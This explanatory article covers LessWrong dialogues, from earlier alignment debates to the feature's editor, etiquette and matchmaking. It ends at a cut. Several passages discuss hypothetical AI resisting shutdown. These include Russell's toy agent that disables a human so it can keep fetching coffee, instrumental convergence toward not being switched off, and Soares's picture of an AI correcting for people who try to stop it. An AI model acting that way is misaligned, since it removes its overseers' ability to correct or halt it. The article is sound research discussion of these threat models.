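# LessWrong dialogues: a format for written conversations between researchers

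## How researchers' conversations were published before 2023

A LessWrong dialogue is a post that a few invited people write together, turn by turn in a shared editor, and then publish under all their names. LessWrong is a discussion forum where much writing about AI alignment appears, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. The forum added dialogues in 2023. By then, researchers had been arguing in public for fifteen years through alternating blog posts, dated letters, a Facebook thread and edited chat logs. The chat logs made the forum's developers want to build something better.

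Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit, runs LessWrong. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from users of higher standing count for more. Moderators curate some posts, promoting them on the site and emailing them to subscribers. Users also vote in an annual review on which posts have lasted. The review takes place about a year after the end of the year it covers, so users voted on posts from 2019 in the winter of 2020–21. A companion site, the Alignment Forum, shows the more technical alignment posts from LessWrong. Anyone can read it, but only members can comment, and membership is meant for people who work in the field.

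### Cruxes

A crux in a disagreement is a belief that, if you gave it up, would change your mind about the main question. Suppose Ana wants her town to build a bridge and Ben opposes it. Ana would drop the plan if she learned that fewer than a thousand drivers a day would cross, so the traffic figure is a crux for her. If Ben would support the bridge if he learned that more than a thousand would cross, the figure is a double crux, a crux they share, and a decent traffic forecast should bring them to agreement. But if Ben only cares about the herons that nest on the bank, the forecast could change Ana's mind but not his, so arguing about traffic might not settle the disagreement.

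The bridge example works partly because "would people use it?" has been turned into a number. LessWrong users call this operationalisation, which means restating a vague question in terms that someone could check. Researchers arguing about the future of AI find this much harder than Ana and Ben do.

### Blog posts, letters and a Facebook thread

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong the following year, debated whether a self-improving AI could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world. They answered each other in full blog posts on Overcoming Bias. Part of the debate was about how general a machine's skills could be. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a chat log with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected AI builders to have to train systems separately in many domains, because skills in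 one would not carry over to another. Yudkowsky had replied that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars.

Alternating posts let Hanson and Yudkowsky each lay out a whole case but did not require either to say what would change his mind. The argument about who had been right outlived the debate, and a dated forecast or two in 2008 would have prevented some of it. By 2021 Yudkowsky took GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own had been. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but he also counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Yudkowsky had got wrong in 2008. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*,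 a reader's notes on the later chat logs, Yudkowsky thought he had made a correct argument about a different subject, while Ngo thought Yudkowsky's central abstractions were messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky had expected.

For the *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser questioned Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Muehlhauser headed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His exchanges with Goertzel and Wang read more like letters, with long messages that are each dated. He began each exchange by listing half a dozen statements that both sides accepted, including that AGI was likely this century and that it was a potential existential risk, and then looked for where they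 disagreed.

With Goertzel, who chaired the AI company Novamente, the opening list did not keep the talk narrow for long. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser guessed that their real difference lay in how to reason about anything at all, and he asked several large questions at once, along with one about a joke that Goertzel had tweeted. Goertzel's answer took in consciousness, ethics, extrasensory perception, the problem of induction, the axioms behind probability theory and the social skills of LessWrong readers. Muehlhauser replied to most of it, point by point. A week later Goertzel was warning that consciousness and psychic phenomena alone would make the interview longer than either of them had time for. By April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser had found a better sort of question. He named one argument, the philosopher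 Nick Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence, and asked which parts of it failed to persuade Goertzel. (Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as resources or not being switched off.)

Muehlhauser's exchange with Wang, a researcher at Temple University, stayed closer to one question. Muehlhauser wanted the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities, and *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records thirteen days of discussion about why Wang disagreed. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so the goals its designers give it will not necessarily stay in control. He thought safety would therefore have to come mainly from educating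 the machine, as parents educate a child, and that nobody can work out how to educate a machine before knowing how to build it. Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AGI would adapt its intermediate goals but protect its final ones, because an agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if it keeps them.

This was close to a double crux, though neither man used the term. Wang's main reason for waiting depended on final goals changing with experience, and if they do change, the case for designing them carefully in advance is much weaker. Wang wrote on 20 April that they had made their different beliefs clear and that it would be inefficient to keep trying to convince each other, and the exchange ended there. They explained their disagreement well but made no attempt to settle it. Anyone planning such a conversation could learn from one reader's complaint that Muehlhauser had filled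 a paragraph with LessWrong jargon and links explaining it, which the reader found alienating and possibly condescending towards a guest.

An unplanned exchange began in 2019 when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered in the comments with a toy model. In it, an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, but the agent can press a button to switch off the human first. The agent's best policy is then to press the button, even though it was designed without hatred or a survival instinct.

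LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic. He thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards, and he listed further defences, including a second machine designed solely to stop the first. Zador added that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, since they might retaliate. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem and then criticised the answer. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's leading researchers, then summed up both sides and proposed that the disagreement came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun later listed four things on which they might agree, starting with the fact that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He thought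 they still differed on how likely people are to accidentally build a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective nobody can change.

Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, copied the comments into a post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He improved the formatting, fixed some typos and offered to make edits for anyone he had quoted. He also praised Bengio, who facilitated part of the thread by asking questions, keeping the discussion on track and summing up, rather than mainly arguing a side. LeCun might not have written his list without Bengio.

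*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* assessed Pace's transcript of a Facebook debate for the annual review. The reviewer, who had been trying to prove theorems about power-seeking when the thread appeared, thought the debate was historically important but that few people had changed their minds. The reviewer also thought the participants had missed the real question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and some uncertainty about what the agent's objective will be. This is a fair criticism of the content. A commenter on the transcript criticized the format, writing that "a Facebook thread is a terrible format for a public debate", and added that they would never have come across the debate without Pace's copy.

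### The MIRI conversations

In the autumn of 2021 MIRI opened several channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited people who disagreed with its researchers to debate them. The first conversation was between Yudkowsky and Ngo, then at OpenAI, with MIRI's Nate Soares as moderator. In the second part, Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, became the main opponent. Other participants included Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes, Jaan Tallinn, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and MIRI's Rob Bensinger. The logs came out from November onwards on MIRI's blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, with audio versions of most of them.

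MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", and the editors cut very little. They say they removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to be cited. They fixed typos, reworded a handful of confusing sentences and added paragraph breaks, figures and links. Putting the messages in order was harder, because two people typing at once answer each other late or answer the message before last. The editors moved some messages to improve the flow and marked the moves with extra timestamps. In the first log, a question from Ngo stamped 11:32 appears below a reply from Yudkowsky stamped 11:27 and 11:33, so the times show that Ngo asked before Yudkowsky had finished.

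The conversations also continued outside the chat, in Google Docs, where Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries and others replied. The editors included all of this in the posts and colour-coded it, with one colour for Ngo and Yudkowsky, another for everybody else in the chat, and others for the documents and for inline comments. For the last log, Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, they also needed colours for emails and follow-ups.

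Bensinger did most of the work of turning the logs into posts, and Matt Graves, Oliver Habryka, Ray Arnold and others helped with the formatting. When the LessWrong team announced a prototype for holding such exchanges on the site itself, in *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*, it recalled that people had "via a laborious process shoehorned" the Discord logs into the LessWrong editor. Shah and Yudkowsky finished talking on 14 November 2021, and their log appeared three and a half months later, on 2 March 2022.

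Yudkowsky's notes at the top of the first log are the most useful part of the series for anyone about to hold such a conversation. He had wanted to address the places where he thought Ngo was likely to be stuck, while Ngo had come with questions. On rereading the log, Yudkowsky saw that he often looked as if he were dodging them. He thought the conversation would have gone better if both had stated their positions first, or if he had simply answered what Ngo asked.

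He also asked readers to summarise the log with phrases like "Eliezer replied that" rather than "Eliezer's main idea is". Every opponent has different sticking points, he said, so his arguments change drastically with the opponent. A crux in any published conversation is specific to the two people talking, and may not be the consideration that either would put first in an essay.

These conversations were still somewhat improvised when Scott Alexander, a blogger, held a follow-up chat with Yudkowsky. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* opens with Alexander asking how they should go about it, and Yudkowsky answering that they had been "very much winging it". Alexander had brought an agenda and assumed they could both edit the log before it was published.

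### How hard alignment is, and how suddenly AGI arrives

Ngo and Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of alignment. Yudkowsky argued that once someone builds AGI, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. After that, too many people will be able to destroy the world with it. He concluded that somebody must use AGI during that period for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His stand-in example, which he said he did not plan to carry out, was to build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the chips AI runs on. He argued that any act of that size requires a powerful search through possible plans for ones that score well, and that a machine capable of such a search is dangerous by default.

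Ngo asked about a different pivotal act, getting AI to do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was worse because it would require an AI that can write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, abilities he considered more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. Sixteen minutes after saying hello, Ngo wrote, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end".

Finding Yudkowsky's crux took longer. Ngo suggested that AI might come to understand the world far better than people do while being much less "agentic", or less given to pursuing goals of its own, and asked whether this was a crux for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did not answer yes or no, but said he would have learned very exciting facts about intelligence if certain problems turned out not to be search problems. He thought people tend to expect this because they imagine one ability without another when they do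 not see what the two have in common. As an example, he said that nobody can build a system that drives red cars superbly but could not easily learn to drive blue ones.

Ngo got further when he asked about an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky replied that if a pivotal act needed nothing more than theorems, that would at once become the obvious line of research. He granted that a fairly shallow system might prove something just out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising a vast number of proof patterns, but he denied that helping with alignment is much like that. Within about an hour, they had moved from "is alignment hard?" to a much better question, something like "can an AI do alignment research with the sort of thinking that proves theorems, or does it need the sort that could also take over the world?" They did not settle that question.

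Soares illustrated Yudkowsky's side by comparing a plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and around mirrors, refocusing and redirecting itself whenever something interferes. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aims are further interference. Alignment then means asking for a beam that corrects for every disturbance except those that come from people, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

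The second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky went less well. By their own account, they spent much of it on how to reason about such questions. The reader behind Issawiki found it frustrating, partly because Ngo kept asking questions without stating his own view. The reader thought the main cruxes were two that Soares had raised: whether AI could end the period of acute danger while its thinking was still "non-scary", and whether such AI would be around long enough for people to learn from it. The reader also wished Soares had pushed the two harder to stick to the subject.

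Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether progress would be gradual or abrupt. Christiano held the "soft takeoff" view that GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and that people would scale it up over the coming decades with effects that grew steadily and predictably. Yudkowsky held the "hard takeoff" view that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody found out how, AGI would come as a surprise and very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

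Much of the discussion was about past technology, and the chat format had the advantage of letting readers see how an estimate changed. Yudkowsky saw DeepMind's Go programs of 2016 and 2017 as a sudden jump. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky worked through the figures together, and Christiano at first put AlphaZero, the later and stronger program, about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky distrusted the unit, handicap stones, and asked for Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. Christiano recalculated and found that AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012. Earlier progress had been roughly 200 points a year, so five years had brought sixteen years' worth of improvement. After allowing for extra hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of trend, which he wrote was "a lot bigger than 5", but he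 did not change his mind about takeoff.

Cotra's restatement of the disagreement, in the next log from Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, was the clearest either side got. She used the example of the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. For Yudkowsky, she said, that flight corresponds to the arrival of AGI, and everything up to now is the history of travel before aeroplanes. For Christiano, it corresponds to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, and the present corresponds to the decades in which investment turned flimsy prototypes into airliners.

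### A forecast that came due

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to bet but had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity. Yudkowsky pointed out that each of them believed his own view fitted the present world perfectly well, so each would forecast the next few years by extending the same trends. Both views predicted something like business as usual until quite near the end.

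Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that could be settled by a fixed date. In November 2021 they gave their odds that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians, which has six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless the subjects of problems 3 and 6 suggested that problem 3 would be harder for a machine.

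Christiano also worked out the stakes in advance. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, log₂(16/8), for having given it 16% against Christiano's 8%. If it did not happen, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, log₂(92/84), for having given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

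Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in July 2025 Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six IMO problems within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, and that the IMO's own graders gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model got the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025). The terms were disputed because the two men had written "by the end of 2025" at one point and "before the IMO" at another. Christiano argued for the stricter wording in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

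So Yudkowsky won his bit. But both systems had failed on problem 6, a case Christiano had also allowed for. He had said that a gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problems, would shift his view in the same direction but by less.

The bet may not be much evidence about takeoff, and Christiano doubted from the start that it would be. He called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Yet he also said that a gold medal might raise his chance of a hard takeoff by twenty points. Yudkowsky had already named several things that looked likelier in Christiano's world than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end, or someone spending ten trillion dollars on training a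 single model. Those are closer to the real disagreement, but nobody could have checked them by 2025. One reader of the bet admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced it. People who want to operationalise a crux usually have this problem, because the questions that can be settled soon are often not the ones that matter to the argument.

### Habryka's review

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and had helped edit an early version of the first log, later reviewed it and thought it might be the best of the series. He found much of what Yudkowsky and Soares said in the logs both obvious and very important, and regretted having acted as if it were false. He had spent about two years building up a field of alignment research whose members, he now thought, could not accept these arguments because many of their jobs and much of their funding depended on the arguments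 being wrong. He called this one of the biggest mistakes of his life and thought that engaging more closely with the conversations might have prevented it. When a commenter objected that the post had not existed two years earlier, Habryka replied that he had first seen it about eighteen to twenty months before.

But Habryka also found the argument somewhat closed off. The other participants disagreed with Yudkowsky, so the discussion kept returning to why particular hopeful plans would fail. Nobody took the grim conclusion as given and asked what to do next. Habryka would have liked to read that conversation, either between Yudkowsky and Soares or between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The choice of participants matters as much as the format here, because two people who share a premise can work out what follows from it without a sceptic drawing them back to debate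 the premise.

A LessWrong moderator curated the first log soon after it appeared. The moderator wrote in the accompanying note that they hoped to see more conversations like this between researchers, and wanted to make such conversations easier to hold and publish on the site.

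## Writing and publishing a dialogue on LessWrong

Ruby (2023), in *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*, announced the first version of the feature on 1 April. Ruby's team at LessWrong wanted to host conversations like MIRI's without copying them from Discord by hand. Participants would type on LessWrong itself. They could talk in private and publish the edited result, or talk in public while readers commented. Readers would be able to comment on a particular turn, and the front page would show how many turns had appeared since their last visit. The team planned to arrange a few debates itself and perhaps open the feature to everyone later.

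Ruby demonstrated the format in the announcement by having two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Claude+, a version of Anthropic's Claude, discuss "AI safety via debate", a proposal to have AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Ruby told Claude+ to be optimistic about the proposal and GPT-4 to be pessimistic. Four minutes after its opening turn, Claude+ had agreed that human judges could not oversee advanced AI by themselves. Ruby found this "kind of suspicious" and changed the subject to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles. GPT-4 looked for loopholes in the principles. A reader objected that the principles are meant to steer training, so they don't need to be free of loopholes. When Ruby showed GPT-4 the comment, it conceded the point and then repeated its objection. Another reader tried two other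 debates with GPT-4, and both ended with one side arguing "A, nevertheless B" and the other "B, nevertheless A".

By the end, the models had exchanged wedding vows and Ruby had accused Claude+ of cheating on GPT-4 with Google's Bard. Because of the date, several readers could not tell whether the feature was real, and one was shocked to find a "Subscribe to debate" option in the menu.

### From "debate" to "dialogue"

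One reader thought debates did not belong on LessWrong, which asks commenters to explain rather than persuade. The reader argued that debates split people into camps, make them want to win, and leave the audience thinking that whoever won was right, and thought an ordinary comment thread would be better. The reader also wondered whether these conversations seemed better than other kinds only because they were new.

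Another commenter agreed that "debate" was the wrong word because it suggested a fight to convince the audience, which the commenter hoped the feature would reduce. But this commenter had a different kind of conversation in mind. Participants would sign up in advance to discuss a fairly definite topic, and would be vetted so that they could trust one another. Readers would not be able to vote on individual contributions, so the conversation would not turn into a popularity contest.

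"Conversation" seemed too confusing as a name. Somebody suggested "New Dialogue", and the commenter was convinced after trying it in phrases like "Invite X to dialogue with you". The best argument for the change came from a participant who said that people can easily hold a debate in something called a dialogue, while the reverse is awkward. Each group could then set its own rules. For example, one person might defend a position against two others, with a fourth as facilitator. The reader who had started the argument decided on reflection that the problem was the framing and not necessarily the mechanism, but still wanted a new name.

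One reader defended the word "debate" too, because they thought that people are good at competitive games and that competition could bring out all the evidence on both sides. This reader wanted to assign sides at random so that nobody became too invested. That might work for gathering arguments, but it is a poor way to look for cruxes, because people may not hold any of the beliefs behind the side they are assigned. Ruby's demonstration had a similar problem, since Claude+ was defending its view only because Ruby had told it to.

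### The launch

Ben Pace opened dialogues to every LessWrong user in October 2023 with *Announcing Dialogues*. He described posts as a place for monologues, comment sections as a place where everyone talks to everyone, and dialogues as a place for a few invited people to talk to each other.

Pace hoped that dialogues would get people to explain in public, and in depth, how they think the world works. An essayist writes for anyone, and has to guess what readers already know and where they will object. In a dialogue, you only have to explain yourself to the person you are talking to, who can tell you when an explanation has failed. Pace thought this was easier for the writers, and that readers would get the nuance they normally pick up from overhearing conversations in person. Someone in the April thread had described the idea as a written version of an interview podcast.

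The launch post linked to five dialogues. In one, six people discussed Thomas Kwa's experience of doing research at MIRI. In another, Ruby interviewed Joseph Bloom about choosing AI alignment over biology. The other three were conversations between pairs, about due diligence, deliberate practice, and working in an ecosystem that might be bad for the world. At least one member of the LessWrong team took part in each dialogue, and the three pairs consisted entirely of team members. Pace said the team had run only around ten dialogues and expected to learn more, so the launch post's advice comes mostly from the people who built the feature, talking to colleagues they knew well.

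### Setting up a dialogue

At launch, a user started a dialogue by clicking "New Dialogue" in the menu at the top right of the site, though the button has since moved. The user then entered a title and the names of the people to invite. Those people received a notification and found the dialogue among their drafts.

Pace told users to invite people only with their consent. Oliver Habryka, whose advice Pace included in the launch post, suggested first asking by private message for a dialogue that the participants could publish at the end. He thought a fair number of people would find a long conversation worth their time only if it might be published. It is better to mention publication at the start than to surprise a partner with it several hours in.

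Habryka recommended opening a dialogue with someone you know well by summarizing a disagreement you have had or your past thinking on the topic. With someone you know less well, he would start by asking questions, which makes the dialogue more like an interview. Pace's etiquette is similarly to open with either your position or some questions. Yudkowsky wished afterwards that he and Ngo had begun with their positions.

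A dialogue can have more than two participants, and a third person can be useful even without arguing a side. In the comments on the launch post, one user who was mildly sceptical of nuclear power offered to moderate between a strong supporter and a strong opponent. The Kwa dialogue had six participants and was closer to a group discussion. With that many people, it is harder to keep track of who has yet to answer whom.

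### The editor

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the same feature in November 2023, and *Introducing Dialogues + Donation Debate Week* explains the editor step by step. All the participants work in one shared document. Each has a drafting box labeled with their username, and everyone can see what the others are typing, including sentences they later delete. When you press "submit", your text moves from the box into the conversation above. People outside the conversation can't see any of it until somebody publishes it.

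You can also type in your partner's box, or in a turn your partner has already submitted, but your changes appear only as suggestions, which your partner accepts or rejects. You can drag your own turns to a different place, but you can only suggest moving somebody else's. The participants in a dialogue do the rearranging that MIRI's editors did for the Discord logs.

Participants can edit their own words even after a partner has replied. This helps with fixing typos and muddled sentences, but it can also remove the most interesting part of a conversation, where someone changes their mind. In the MIRI logs, Christiano revises his estimate for AlphaZero. If he had edited the earlier figure instead, readers would have seen only the final one. Participants who change their minds should leave the old view in and add a turn explaining what changed.

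Dialogues can take place live or over several days. Habryka's best experiences were with both people in the editor at once, reading each other's text as it appeared. He thought this made the conversation much more natural and helped each person respond to what the other was unsure or confused about. He was willing to set aside five to ten hours for a dialogue with someone whose work he admired. People who are in different time zones or need a day to think can take turns instead, and the editor notifies them when their partner submits something new.

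Anyone who writes a dialogue over several days should save the draft before leaving, and keeping a copy elsewhere is sensible. The Effective Altruism Forum warned that an unsaved dialogue could disappear between sessions, and LessWrong's developers later acknowledged that shared documents were becoming corrupted for no clear reason. They wanted a new editor partly to prevent this. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced it in March 2026, but existing posts and drafts stayed in the old editor.

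### Interrupting without interrupting

The most unusual rule in Pace's etiquette is that, in a live dialogue, you may write while your partner is writing, and even draft a reply to a turn they haven't finished, provided you let them post it first. Pace thought this gave "all the advantages of interrupt culture" with none of the drawbacks. Friends who interrupt each other can respond as soon as they get the gist or have an idea, but the person speaking may never finish the thought. In the editor, you can start your reply right away while your partner finishes theirs.

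Suppose Ana and Ben argue about their bridge in the editor. Ben starts typing that no bridge is worth losing the herons on the bank. After reading one line, Ana anticipates his point and starts a reply proposing to build the bridge further upstream. Ben then adds that the herons nest upstream too, so Ana deletes her draft and writes something better. If they had been talking, she might have interrupted before he mentioned this, and they would have spent ten minutes on a plan that could not work. If Ben's last sentence had not ruled out her plan, her reply would have been ready when he finished.

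The rule about posting order also keeps the published text readable, without the sorting that the Discord logs needed.

Letting participants see each other's drafts probably has some drawbacks. Ben can see Ana's objection as she writes it, and he may rewrite his turn to deal with it. That saves them some time, but readers never learn that there was an objection, or why Ben qualified his claim so carefully. Some people will also dislike being watched as they write. The benefit is limited to live sessions, because people who take turns over several days are not there to see each other's drafts.

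After lsusr and Ravid (2023) published the first part of a dialogue on what the next level of rationality might be, one of the two, a newcomer to the format, called the experience a blast and much better than comment threads. This participant found it closer to talking than any other written conversation they had tried, because they could see the other person's words as they appeared.

Pace's other rules make up for things people can do without words when they are in the same room. You can write an occasional aside about the conversation itself, to say that you have dinner soon or to ask whether your partner wants time to think. A silent partner might be thinking hard or might have nothing left to say, and you can't see their face in the editor. You shouldn't leave a dialogue for more than a day without telling your partner when to expect an answer. If you have lost interest, you should tell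 your partner so they can stop waiting.

### Cutting and publishing

The participants can cut these asides before they publish. In the dialogue about rationality, the pair often wrote notes to each other that they later deleted, and one of them wished for a separate box at the side to put them in. They kept their digressions but labeled them with headings. One heading marks a tangent about trolling as a core rationality skill, and the next marks the return to the question. Headings like these take a minute to add and let readers skip what they do not need.

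In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, any participant can publish the dialogue without the others' approval, although participants cannot edit each other's text. Everyone in the dialogue then appears as a co-author. Pace suggested that partners check in after a few rounds and agree to publish if they had found the conversation interesting. Readers can comment on a published dialogue as on any other post.

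Habryka recommended publishing early, after three or four substantial exchanges, and adding further turns afterwards. This keeps a dialogue from growing very long before anyone has read it, and lets the participants find out whether people like it before they put in more time. Readers could subscribe to new replies, and each new reply returned the dialogue to a "recent dialogues" section on the front page. But publishing early gives the participants an audience for the rest of the conversation, which may make it harder to admit a mistake. For a disagreement in which somebody might have to back down, it seems safer to finish the dialogue before publishing it.

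Nobody has to publish at all. Habryka had also been using the editor for conversations that he never intended to make public.

### Should the conversation branch?

Several users complained that a dialogue is a single thread. One explained under the launch post that when a person makes several points, the other has to expand on each, and the replies soon get so long that both must start paraphrasing, summarising or ignoring things. Splitting the conversation into branches would make each reply shorter and could allow a deeper discussion of each point. Readers could also follow one branch to the place where the disagreement starts. Another user thought that dialogues as they stood were like chatting on Discord with a plan to publish later, and offered to work on the code for branches. The lack of branches had put off friends whom this user had invited to a dialogue.

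Other users doubted that branches would help much. One had used a diagramming tool to map arguments about a complicated software feature, where points often had several counterpoints that split again. This user thought only certain discussions needed that much branching. Another noted that people often want to answer the ends of several branches with one comment, which a tree does not allow. A more general network would allow it, but this user had never seen one laid out in a way that worked better than a plain thread where people freely quote and link to earlier messages. The user who had proposed branching suggested a compromise, with one main thread and a few side branches that open only when both participants agree.

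A developer built a separate discussion tool in which any quoted passage can start its own thread, and later recreated some LessWrong discussions in it. The recreated discussions were more organised and easier to follow, but they were a nuisance to read because readers had to scroll sideways and click to open each new thread. The developer concluded that the design would not suit LessWrong.

Branches also don't reduce the amount of writing. Suppose Ana makes three points, and each reply makes three points about every point in the previous turn. Ben's first reply has nine points, Ana's next has twenty-seven, and Ben's second has eighty-one. A branching editor could organize all eighty-one, but Ben would still have to write them. He has to choose which points to pursue, and if they are looking for a crux, that choice is most of the work. Dropping a point is mainly harmful when he does it silently,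 because Ana can't tell whether he has conceded it, forgotten it or decided that it doesn't matter. He could mostly prevent this with one sentence listing what he is leaving aside and why.

### Votes on single turns

Readers give karma to a dialogue as a whole, not to its separate turns. One user thought this gave dialogues too little reward for the effort they take, compared with comments. Votes on each turn might earn dialogues more karma, and would also let people skim for the best parts. The user also thought that dialogues between people with different beliefs are harder to write than posts and less pleasant to read, but often more valuable for helping a group reach the truth.

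One user replied that dialogues had no reason to earn more karma than posts, although posts of every kind earn too little compared with comments. Another replied that all of their own dialogues had taken substantially less time than almost any of their posts. The critic looked up those dialogues, found that they had more karma than the ones the complaint was based on, and changed their mind. But the critic also suspected that this user found arguing easier than most people do. Some people take a long time to work out what a partner must believe to have written a given sentence. The effort clearly varies a lot from person to person, and an exchange between two users cannot show what is typical.

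A stronger reason not to have voting on individual turns is the April commenter's worry about a popularity contest. Scores on every turn would show the participants who was winning, even during the conversation if they published it early. Someone who conceded a point could see the other person's score rise. The skimming problem is real, but headings and a summary can address it without scoring the participants against each other.

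### Emails and summaries

LessWrong's curation emails did not display dialogues properly at first. The problem came up when a moderator decided to curate a dialogue about whether people worried about AI should take up public advocacy. The moderator delayed the curation for two or three days so that the team could fix the display before emailing more than ten thousand people.

The moderator suggested adding highlights at the top of the dialogue or takeaways at the end. Someone other than the participants might write these best, since people who have just had a conversation may not know which parts readers find valuable.

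The enthusiastic participant in the rationality dialogue similarly thought that dialogues were great to have, but had yet to find one that was great to read. The tangents that made them fun to write might be the reason, the participant thought. Distilling each dialogue after finishing it could solve this. A reader agreed that a distilled version would be worth much more than the original, but objected that producing one would be much like writing an ordinary post. If so, a dialogue saves its writers time only if they are willing to leave it undistilled.

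Another user proposed having a language model write the summary, with links to the passages it came from. The reader who had raised the objection did not trust language models enough, but thought it could work if the participants checked and approved the summary. LessWrong's policy, introduced with its new editor in 2026, requires a summary written by a language model to go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person has edited it afterwards.

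## Finding a partner and a topic

Unlike an essay, a dialogue needs a second person willing to spend an evening on it, a question that interests both people, and some agreement on format, such as whether they will type at the same time or one will interview the other. In the autumn of 2023, the LessWrong team tried five ways of helping people arrange this.

One user published a dialogue without first finding a willing partner. *Talking at niplav all according to keikaku* listed another user, niplav, as co-author, though niplav had not yet written any of it. A moderator was reluctant to remove niplav as co-author because niplav would then have been unable to reply. The first user, "slightly embarrassed" at not having thought it through, wrote to niplav offering to take the dialogue down and republish it as a short post.

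### Asking in public

People could look for partners by replying to a comment under *Announcing Dialogues*, the launch post. Pace suggested setting a timer for two to five minutes, listing the questions you had been thinking about lately, posting them as a reply and waiting for private messages. You could also write to someone whose list you liked.

Some people offered only topics. One software developer's list included why Occam's razor works, quantum physics, and OpenAI's next release. Others described the partner they wanted. One user hoped to find someone who put the chance of human extinction below 50% if superhuman AGI arrived within fifty years, and someone else whose median forecast for AGI was at least fifty years away. These requests are easier to answer because readers know immediately whether they fit. Stating your own view also works. One user proposed discussing how evil a person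 ought to be, answered "zero", and soon heard from someone willing to defend a different answer.

Habryka offered half a dozen topics, most with a paragraph explaining his view. For example, he did not understand why people thought alignment research had sped up, since it seemed to him to have stayed at the same pace or slowed over two or three years. The reply he accepted was about the basic case for AI risk. It came from a user who largely shared his outlook and thought the conversation would go better if the two people's views were not too far apart at the start.

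Several users offered to interview or facilitate instead of arguing a side. One suggested this as a low-effort way for people to publish views they did not feel like turning into a whole post.

People who did not want to post questions publicly could fill out a private matchmaking form. Only the LessWrong team saw the answers, and the team would introduce two people only if they seemed to suit each other. Users did not have to risk posting a public list that nobody answered, but someone on the team had to read the forms and think of pairs.

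### A party and a poll

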